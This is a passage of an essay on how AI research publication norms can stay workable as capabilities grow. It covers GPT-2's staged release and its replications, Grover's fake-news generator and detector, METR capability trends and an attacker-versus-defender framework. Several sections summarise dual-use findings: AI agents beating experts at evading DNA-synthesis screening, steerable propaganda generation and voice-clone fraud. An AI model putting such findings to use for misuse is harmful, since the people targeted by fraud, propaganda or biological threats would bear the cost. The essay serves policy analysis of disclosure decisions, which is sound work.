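# Publication norms for AI research that remain workable as capabilities grow

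## What a publication norm decides, and why growing capabilities strain it

A publication norm is a shared expectation or rule about what research people disclose, to whom, when and in what detail. Most fields have such norms, but few write them down. AI researchers inherited a norm that favours openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point to two signs of this. Leading conferences were moving towards open review and demanding code and data from authors, and researchers protested when a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, chose to put its papers behind a subscription. The norm now has to cover both research about AI systems, such as how to train them, test them or get round their safeguards, and the findings that AI systems themselves produce, which may include a mathematical proof, a candidate drug or a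 flaw in a web browser.

A norm differs from a law mainly in who enforces it. Courts enforce a law against everyone in a jurisdiction, whereas a norm is enforced by the people who share it, as when a conference rejects a paper, a funder declines to renew a grant, or colleagues disapprove. A company's product policy governs what customers may do with a service, so a firm can forbid its chatbot to discuss pathogens and still publish everything about how it trained the chatbot. A secrecy order is a government's command to a particular holder of particular information, with penalties for disobedience. These categories can overlap, since a statute can require laboratories to adopt a norm and a company can write one into its internal rules. The difference in enforcement matters to anyone drafting a norm, because a competent group that never accepted it may publish what others have agreed to withhold.

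### The parts of a disclosure

People often talk about publishing a piece of research as if it were a single act. In fact a researcher can release some parts and keep others back. Take an imaginary AI system that finds security flaws in software:

| Part | What it would be in this case |
|---|---|
| The fact that a result exists | A statement that the system finds serious flaws in popular browsers |
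| The central idea | A sentence or two on why it works, for instance that a second model tests each suspected flaw by trying to trigger it |
| Detailed methods | The training recipe, the prompts, the settings and the approaches that failed |
| Code | The programs that run the search |
| Data | The examples that the model learned from, or the list of flaws it found |
| Model weights | The trained model's numerical parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter |
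| A ready-made tool | A packaged program that takes a target and returns a working attack |

The lower an item is in the table, the less skill, time and money its recipient generally needs to reach the same end, although the order is only rough. A team can run the system from the weights without understanding it, while one that has only the paper may understand the system well but lack the computing power to build it.

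Conclusions can also be published without the evidence behind them. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended heavily on it. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot tell whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly.

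*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) turns this kind of separation into a general rule. It proposes four levels of disclosure that separate openness about evidence from openness about capability, so that a laboratory could support a safety claim without releasing material that makes misuse easier. The requirements increase with the stakes, from a minimum for exploratory work to the full protocol for claims that will inform decisions about deployment or governance.

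What to release is one of three choices, along with when and to whom. Whittlestone and Ovadya call these content, timing and distribution. Release might come immediately, after a fixed delay, or after some event such as a repair. The audience might be everyone, a group of registered researchers, the makers of the affected software or a single government agency. Because the three choices interact, "should we publish?" usually has no good answer until someone separates them. The inventors of the flaw-finder could announce its existence today, send the list of flaws to the browser makers the same afternoon, publish the method in three months and never release the weights.

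### Information hazards and dual-use research

The usual term for the danger of publishing, "information hazard", comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an obvious example of such information. The definition covers only true information, so it excludes fabricated results and propaganda. Because it includes potential spread, the risk begins before anyone publishes, as soon as there is a file that somebody could steal or leak.

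Several of Bostrom's categories closely fit the table above. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the pathogen's sequence or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without them, because the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to attempt it and succeed. The top row of the table is therefore not automatically safe to release. An attention hazard can arise even from information already in print, because someone who wants to do harm has countless avenues to search, and an article that singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. Clumsy concealment can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

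Bostrom set out to catalogue these harms and explicitly did not weigh them against the benefits of information. Calling a result an information hazard therefore identifies a potential harm but leaves open whether the result should stay unpublished. People who use the term loosely tend to conflate the two.

Dual-use research is research that can be used for both good and harm. For example, a speech synthesis method that restores a voice to a patient who can no longer speak also lets a fraudster imitate a victim's relative on the phone. Much AI research would qualify, because general capabilities have many uses. "Dual use" is therefore a poor test for what to withhold, since a norm that restricted everything with a conceivable harmful use would restrict nearly the whole field.

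### What openness is for

Openness has several purposes, and they do not all need the same parts of a disclosure. It lets other people check a result, which usually takes the methods and often the code and data. It gives credit, for which a dated and specific public claim may be enough. It speeds progress, because researchers build on one another's work. It helps journalists, regulators and rival scientists hold a company to account, which they can do only for what they can find out about. It also gives universities and firms in poorer countries access to things they could not afford to make, but a paper describing a very expensive model is little use to them without the weights.

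A partial release can therefore serve some of these purposes fully and others not at all. For example, announcing a result without the methods secures credit for it but leaves others unable to check it. A norm of being "as open as possible" doesn't help with such a case, and drafters do better to ask which purpose each omission would damage.

AI research is already less open than the rhetoric suggests. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or laboratories always publish a fully runnable system, and that many leave out the models, data or source code needed for a straightforward replication. Researchers also choose which results to publicise and to whom. Their reasons are mostly practical or commercial. Selective disclosure is therefore not new in AI, although Whittlestone and Ovadya stress that this does not justify further restriction.

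### The disagreement between openness and prudence

Whittlestone and Ovadya start from a conflict within the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. One principle calls for restricting public dissemination when misuse of an AI system would endanger public health or safety and is highly probable, while another holds that AI research should remain open and accessible to all. They were writing in the year OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 split the field, and they wanted to know what the two sides actually disagreed about.

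Some people value openness for its own sake and will oppose any restriction. But the authors suggest that most disputes come down to more specific beliefs, and they single out three kinds.

Publishing AI research may help malicious actors, while restricting it may concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups and nations. Someone who worries mainly about the second risk can accept everything said about the first and still want a paper published.

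Beliefs about efficacy concern whether restriction works. If the motive to develop a technology is strong enough, another group will probably develop and release it anyway. But a delay may give people time to build defences, as it commonly does in computer security. Bostrom had raised a related doubt about military research. Secrets may leak faster as the technological lead grows, and it may be infeasible to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond what the enemy has. If so, inventing faster does not lengthen the lead, and both sides reach the more destructive weapons sooner.

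Beliefs about future needs affect how early people want to build norms and review processes. Someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon has reason to start now, even if present systems hardly need these measures, while someone who thinks such systems are a long way off will see less point in taking on the burden yet.

This breakdown is useful because evidence can inform each belief, which it cannot do for a general preference for openness. Threat modelling with outside specialists helps assess risk, and the record of how quickly others reproduced withheld work helps assess efficacy. Measurements of capability help assess future needs, and since 2019 they have settled much of what was then guesswork.

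For anyone rethinking a norm, Whittlestone and Ovadya list five questions:

1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. Under what circumstances should each type of release apply?
3. What process should govern the decision?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who should manage and fund all this?

Discussion tends to stay on the first two. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a typical statement from Google, which said that it reviews research for potential abuse before sharing it, and considers the scale of benefit relative to the downside, the nature and uniqueness of the work, and the options for mitigation. These factors are sensible, but Google does not say in the quoted passage who weighs them. Biology and computer security had gone further by 2019, with specialist organisations that classify microorganisms by risk level and standing bodies that manage the disclosure of dangerous technical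 information. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that such institutions could partly address the worry about concentrated power, because they would make it harder for a laboratory to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to itself. They also suggested assessing risk at the start of a project, before there is anything to withhold, but conceded that this is hard when the project aims for a very general capability.

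### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of that growth is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and, for most of them, takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One can write the curve as

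p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the agent's predicted chance of success, b a number that sets how steeply success falls off, and h the time horizon. When t equals h, the predicted chance is one half.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a contractor, rather than someone who already knows the code.

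For 2019 to 2025, METR (2026) put the doubling time of the frontier horizon at about seven months. The pace has since quickened to a doubling every four months on the plot that METR had been publishing, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models have also begun to outgrow METR's tasks, and in May 2026 METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using tasks estimated to take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. In a year, the horizon grows a little over threefold at the old pace and eightfold at the new one. If the new pace held, a committee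 that revises its disclosure rules every two years would each time be writing for systems with a horizon 64 times longer than before.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling every four months, an error of that size amounts to nearly five months of progress. That is a problem for a rule with an exact threshold, but it makes little difference to the overall trend. The analysis did not test whether METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself.

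The larger reservation is that METR's software tasks have success criteria a computer can check, and progress has been weaker where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's internal measurements show similar unevenness. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, but in a breakdown by type of task the rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

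Checkable tasks matter a good deal for publication norms because they make up much of the work of reproducing a technical result. Someone rebuilding a withheld method writes code, runs it, and compares the score with the published one. Choosing which result is worth reproducing still takes judgement, but they can get that from an announcement.

Growing capabilities strain a publication norm in three ways. First, a group that never agreed to the norm can reproduce a withheld result sooner and with fewer experts. Second, a reader who could not have turned a technical paper into a working attack can ask a model to do it. Third, AI systems produce results faster than referees, software maintainers and safety reviewers can examine them.

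## How to find the assumptions a norm rests on

Each of these pressures weakens a norm by making false an assumption, usually unwritten, that its drafters made, such as that few people could repeat the work. In one sentence of the conclusion to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers to avoid overfitting to present-day technologies and to find norms that can adapt to more powerful ones. A statistical model overfits when it follows the quirks of its own data so closely that it predicts new data badly, and a norm can likewise be fitted so closely to present systems that it fails once they change.

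A norm can fail in two opposite ways. It can become too loose, as when a conference lets authors release any text generator whose output a careful reader can recognise, and the generators then improve until no reader can. It can also become too strict, when it keeps restricting something that is already widely available.

The two errors differ in how easily people can correct them. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, points out that researchers can always release work later but can never take it back, which is a reason to lean towards caution, although a strong version of that principle would paralyse useful research. A stale restriction is easy to lift in principle, but often nobody has much reason to lift it, because the laboratory loses little by keeping it and the people who would benefit may not know what they are missing. Jack Clark,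 who worked on the release of OpenAI's GPT-2, made a related point when he called policy "a ratchet", because governments rarely give back a power once they have it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### Writing the reason down

A drafter can look for both errors in advance with a procedure of four steps:

1. Write the norm as "do X because Y". If there are several reasons, give each its own line.
2. Turn Y into something that someone can measure.
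3. Say what result would make Y false.
4. Name who would notice, and when they will look.

Suppose a laboratory withholds its training code because only a few rich companies could build the system without it. The laboratory can test whether that reason still holds by tracking the lowest price at which an outside team has built something equivalent. It might decide that the reason fails once anyone does so for less than $10,000, and ask a named staff member to check public code repositories every three months.

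Most stated reasons fail at the second step. "Because it could be misused" will never become false, so a restriction that rests on it never ends. The digital-rights group EFF made a similar complaint about GPT-2 in February 2019. It took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Specific reasons also make it harder for a company to use risk as a pretext because, as Crootof points out, outsiders can weigh a stated reason against the commercial benefit of secrecy and criticise it in public if it is weak. For the same reason, the person who checks Y should not gain from the rule.

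Permissive norms also rest on assumptions that need to be identified. In "Publish the weights, because the model is too weak to hurt anyone," the assumption is the clause after "because." As capabilities grow, it is likely to become false sooner than the assumptions behind restrictive norms.

### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 is a good test case because OpenAI explained its decisions at every stage and enough time has passed to check the explanations. OpenAI trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's 14 February announcement of the model, listed the malicious uses the company feared: misleading news articles, online impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI released only the smallest version, with a paper and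 the code for generating text, and withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset.

The company did not expect to keep such a model from others for long. It knew that some researchers could reproduce and publish its results, and hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first, while giving the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure the decision was right.

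In May this became a staged release, in which OpenAI would publish successively larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI would use the time between them to analyse risks and benefits.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
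| May | 355 million | Large samples of output from all four sizes, part of the training data, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, and a document describing the model's biases |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Meanwhile, outside researchers worked with models that were not available to the public. In May, OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions with partners in AI and security, and in August it named four of these partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe the models' text. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the models. The University of Oregon designed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still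 work after someone retrains a model on specialised material.

In one Cornell study, 72 per cent of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had helped choose the GPT-2 samples. This made OpenAI more cautious about releasing the largest model. In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of that model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Because the largest model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more inclined to release it.

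The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that misuse was possible. OpenAI found people discussing spam and phishing but no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model in practice. This finding is less reassuring than it sounds because OpenAI had not yet released the largest version, so the evidence mostly concerns the smaller ones. The company also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

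The detection results were the least encouraging. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. The gap matters because people write most of what a platform has to check. Suppose 100 posts in 10,000 come from a machine and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. It will catch 95 of the machine's posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts will be human-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten.

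### The replications

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had reproduced it too, and promised in the post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* to publish a full-size version on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. Crootof reports that Leahy then held it back to help establish a norm of responsible release.

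Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult and requiring specialised knowledge, but neither student had worked on language models before. They took published code from another project, Grover, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. They rebuilt the withheld dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The training run needed about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried. They published the weights in August, when OpenAI had released models only up to its third size.

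Their substitute for the dataset stayed in use long after the controversy ended. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month.

Gokaslan also thought OpenAI's delay was too long by the standards of computer security, where researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a software flaw. By November, other groups had published language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule anyway to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". It also hoped the full model would help people detect its output, since detectors trained on text from larger models had proved more accurate and robust.

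### Grover and the case for publishing

That last argument had already appeared in May, in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019). The team built Grover to write fake news so that defenders could study it. Its three versions used the same architecture as GPT-2, and the largest had the same 1.5 billion parameters. The team then turned Grover into a detector. Trained on 5,000 of Grover's articles, it told them from human ones with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the best alternative. An attacker could build a similar generator for about $35,000, including the cost of the data. The team therefore concluded that keeping generators private would do little to stop attackers and would take the best detector away from everyone else.

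The norm here is "publish the generator, because the generator is the best detector". It is easy to test, and the same paper reports conditions under which it fails. Detection accuracy fell below 81 per cent when the generator was larger than the detector, and rose above 98 per cent when the detector was larger. The argument therefore assumes that defenders have a model at least as big as the attacker's. It also assumes that they have enough examples of the attacker's output. With only a few articles from the attacker's model to learn from, the detector did little better than chance, although adding output from a smaller version of Grover raised accuracy to around 78 per cent. (This supports staged release, since it suggests that publishing the small versions first already helps defenders.) Attackers can also adapt. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the Grover team later found that if someone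 ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept the ones that passed, those were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them.

The two teams behaved more alike than their arguments suggest. Grover's makers published their code, but for several months researchers had to email them for the larger weights. Crootof attributes this restriction partly to OpenAI's reasoning.

### Checking the assumptions behind the delay

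OpenAI's posts contain the reasons for its rule, although it never stated the rule as "do X because Y". From those reasons, one can reconstruct the assumptions a drafter might have listed in February 2019.

| Reason to withhold the larger models | What would make it false | Who could notice | Position in November 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few groups can train one | Newcomers do it | Anyone who follows public releases | False since August |
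| Larger versions are clearly more convincing | Readers' ratings level off | Cornell | Doubtful for the last step |
| Delay lets defenders build good detectors | Accuracy stalls short of what platforms need | OpenAI, Texas and the Grover team | About 95 per cent, still too low |
| People will misuse them | They become available and nobody does | Platforms, and OpenAI in part | Hardly tested for the largest |

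The first reason stopped holding within six months, and most of the case for delay depended on it. Defenders gain little from another three months if attackers can download an equivalent model in the meantime. OpenAI then justified the delay largely by its wish to provide a test case. It was open about this and had called the release an experiment from the beginning, but the main purpose of the delay had still shifted from preventing misuse to demonstrating a process.

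Advocates of openness can change their reasons too. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When Socher's team published its own language model, CTRL, in full later that year, Socher accepted that they were dangerous and argued that this made openness more important. Socher was defending the same policy for nearly the opposite reason. Such a change may be justified, and writing down the reasons doesn't prevent it, but a written list lets other people see that the reasons have changed.

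### What the same ability costs in 2026

The cost of training a model like GPT-2 has since fallen so far that withholding one would now be pointless. OpenAI's original training run took seven days and would have cost about $43,000. About five years later, a single rented machine could do it in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Andrej Karpathy, the engineer in that headline, also maintains *nanochat*, a public program that trains a small language model from start to finish. In January 2026, a model trained with it beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. The training took three hours and cost $73. By March it took two hours and cost $48, or around $15 on spare cloud capacity.

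Karpathy, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), put the decline at about 2.5 times a year. If so, the cost t years after 2019 is roughly

C(t) = $43,000 / 2.5^t

and it falls below $1,000 after ln(43) / ln(2.5), or about 4.1 years. A laboratory that had resolved in 2019 to withhold the model for as long as training one cost more than $1,000 could have pencilled in 2023 for the end of the restriction. The formula is only a smooth line between two dates, and it would have been somewhat too optimistic for the $672 run. The tests also measure general ability, which is not the same as skill at propaganda. But nobody needs a precise forecast to see that the restriction had a limited life. Nor does the decline depend only on human effort any more, since METR (2026) cites AI agents that found ways to speed up nanochat's training.

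Cost was a poor guide to when the first outsider would succeed, because the Brown students used someone else's computers, but it is a better guide to when almost anyone could. People setting a norm to keep a model from a few capable groups need to watch for the first outside success. If the norm is aimed at ordinary fraudsters, they can watch for the point when almost anyone could succeed.

### Judging the family a paper belongs to

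One objection to OpenAI's caution in 2019 was that GPT-2's text was too hard to direct. A propagandist wants an article that makes a particular claim, but GPT-2 continued whatever opening it was given and sometimes wandered off the subject. This was a fair description of the model, but it remained a good reason to publish for only about three months.

Grover removed the limit in May. Its makers trained it on news articles with the website, date, author and headline marked as separate fields, and hid some fields at random so that the model learned to fill in whichever were missing. A user could then enter a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism" and receive the article. When Grover rewrote real propaganda this way, readers' average rating of its trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. CTRL, which also lets users steer the text with labels, followed in September.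 OpenAI had already noted in its original post that language models were becoming easier to steer, and gave the example of retraining GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it would write a review to match a chosen star rating.

In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that researchers should assess the family of models and methods that will grow out of a paper, instead of the weaknesses of the single model in it. Another of their examples is research on image generation, which later became useful for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. In the procedure above, "this model can't do it" is a Y, and someone else's next paper can make it false.

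Parameter counts are open to the same criticism, because models of equal size may not be equally good at a given task. Zellers and colleagues compared Grover with GPT-2 at two matching sizes and found Grover much better at predicting news text, probably because its training data consisted entirely of news. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator because this was "equivalent in size" to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. It had copied a number from OpenAI's rule that was only loosely connected to the reason for the rule.

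It is unclear how broad a family of technologies should be. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that "AI" is too broad to be useful, since a lie detector and a robotic soldier raise different problems. GPT-2's family arguably includes every large language model now in use. Someone who predicted in 2019 that this family would produce excellent propaganda tools would have been right, but the prediction could have justified withholding almost anything, and it is little help in judging what withholding one early member would achieve. Looking back in 2024, Clark warned about using imagined future risks to justify present policy, given how hard it is to foresee how severe they will be.

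A narrower version of the exercise avoids much of this. Before release, researchers list the few extensions that a competent group would obviously try next, such as training a larger version, adding a way to steer it or retraining it on specialised data, and ask whether their reason for publishing would still hold after each one. Grover's developers did something close to this for their detector when they noted that models which write text in a different order might escape it.

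### Whether GPT-2 was useful practice

Many people now regard GPT-2 as harmless. The usual defence of OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the full model is that OpenAI was right to practise on a weak system, because the field would need the habit for stronger ones. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, argued at the time that considering the effects of released models was the only sustainable way for AI research to progress.

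This reason is legitimate and should be tested separately. One way to test it is to ask whether others adopted the practice, and at first they did. Besides AI21, Leahy and the Grover team, the company Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot and described how people might misuse it. The Partnership on AI, an industry and research group, began a project on publication norms. People also learned from the weaknesses of OpenAI's process. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, because outside auditors who depend on the developer may fear losing access if they report something unflattering.

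Staged release worked less well for a model that many people wanted and could not easily make themselves. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering access through its own servers before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which also estimates that substantial research into a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. GPT-2 had given the field some practice at studying a model between stages but much less at keeping one secure, since anyone who badly wanted a GPT-2 could train it.

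OpenAI's exercise also didn't test the hardest part of a staged release, which is stopping. The company said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plans. Neither did, and every stage went ahead. The exercise therefore provides no evidence about what a laboratory would do if a check found a problem when competitors were about to publish. Someone planning a staged release today can at least write down, before the first stage, which result would cancel the second.

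## Judging whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

To decide in advance which finding would stop a release, a laboratory needs a way to compare how much publication helps people who would misuse the work with how much it helps people who would guard against them. Shevlane and Dafoe set out a framework for this comparison. It deals with deliberate misuse and leaves out the other purposes of openness, so a bad score is a reason against publishing that other reasons may outweigh. The parts of a disclosure can score differently, so each needs its own comparison.

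### What attackers gain

Publication does little to help attackers if they would have had the knowledge without it, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. An attacker might make the discovery independently or get it from another attacker who did.

More capable AI makes independent discovery more likely, and the best evidence comes from software. Willy Tarreau, who works on the security list of the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), described the change in the comment *Significant raise of reports* (2026). About two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Different people were also reporting the same bugs daily, which had never happened before. In May the kernel's maintainers changed their rules. The *Security bugs* page now says that anyone who finds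 a bug with AI help should treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.

The people who filed these reports wanted the bugs fixed, so the duplicates are only indirect evidence about attackers. Attackers can, however, run the same tools on the same code. The pattern also applies less well to other research. Shevlane and Dafoe note that finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, and that many people who could rebuild a model from a paper could not have come up with the idea themselves.

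Absorption capacity is a reader's ability to understand and apply published research. It depends partly on the attackers, who may not follow research at all, and partly on how authors present their work. Most recent experiments on it are in biology, where AI has raised it a good deal for tasks done on a computer and much less for laboratory work.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. In one task, the researchers gave both groups the published article behind the problem, which made the task similar to reading a dangerous paper. They thought this probably narrowed the gap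 between the groups, since neither had to find the article. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so people may gain more as they learn to use the tools.

The laboratory results look quite different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and the group with models did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Their pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a decrease) to 2.62.

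If a lack of manual skill held these novices back, better models may not help them much, but if bad advice held them back, better models will. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire (2026). The models date from mid-2025. A norm that relies on this trial to justify publishing should therefore have an early expiry date.

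Sufficiency is how much of what an attack requires is in the publication itself. A finished exploit contains nearly everything, while readers of most scientific papers would still need money, equipment and further knowledge. AI agents can now supply some of that knowledge. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on programming laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and evading the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks, and a robot running one OpenAI model's scripts assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Leaving the tedious details out of a paper is therefore a weaker precaution than it was in 2020.

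The screening task is also relevant to transferability, which is how easily people can turn defensive knowledge into an attack, or the reverse. Publishing how a defence works is riskier when agents are good at evading detectors. However, transfer can help either side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of tools that detect software vulnerabilities, which defenders build and attackers can use.

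### What defenders gain

Defenders may already know what a publication would tell them. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish an insight that helps someone build a defence from an alarm that a danger exists. An alarm is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and the paper reveals one of them, but redundant when there is a single obvious way to misuse the technology. The defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, such as Facebook, and may well make the discovery first. More capable AI makes this even more likely. The kernel's maintainers, for instance, often already know about a bug when someone reports it. Smaller defenders know less to begin with. For them, the main change is that a model can help them understand a paper, just as it can help an attacker.

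Defenders also need people with time to respond to warnings. The kernel project had to bring in more maintainers to handle the extra reports, and by May 2026 duplicates were swamping its private list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. AI increased the number of findings faster than the project could find people to deal with them. In biology, governments and companies have started to provide funding. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) reports. Part of the lab's job is to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

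Fields differ most in whether an effective defence exists and what it costs to spread. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes a software flaw entirely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to install locks that had no master key, one building at a time. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. Blaze was following the custom in computer security, where researchers routinely publish flaws, but the fix for locks was expensive and slow.

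With pathogens, there may be no fix. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, so research on making such a virus may help an attacker without leading to any protection. Nuclear engineering differs from software even more. If someone had published uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but knowing how to design a centrifuge would hardly have helped them protect their own.

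### Why AI misuse is hard to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse would be more like the master key than the software flaw. AI automates things that people do, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the useful habit of recognising people by voice, which no software update can remove. Telling the public to be more suspicious puts the burden on them and may make them doubt things that are true. A detector for fake voices might work in principle, but someone would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

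Their description fits much of today's AI research less well. A system that finds flaws in browsers produces knowledge that programmers can act on, so the old computer-security argument for disclosure applies to much of its output. But voice-cloning methods are still as hard to defend against as they said.

More capable AI can speed up the search for a defence, but it cannot guarantee that one exists. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein predictor that still might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. AI seems to help least with spreading a defence once someone has found it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025)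 discusses "trailing-edge" organisations, which lag in security, and points out that an attacker who invests at all will always gain on a defender who does not.

### The Goldilocks zone

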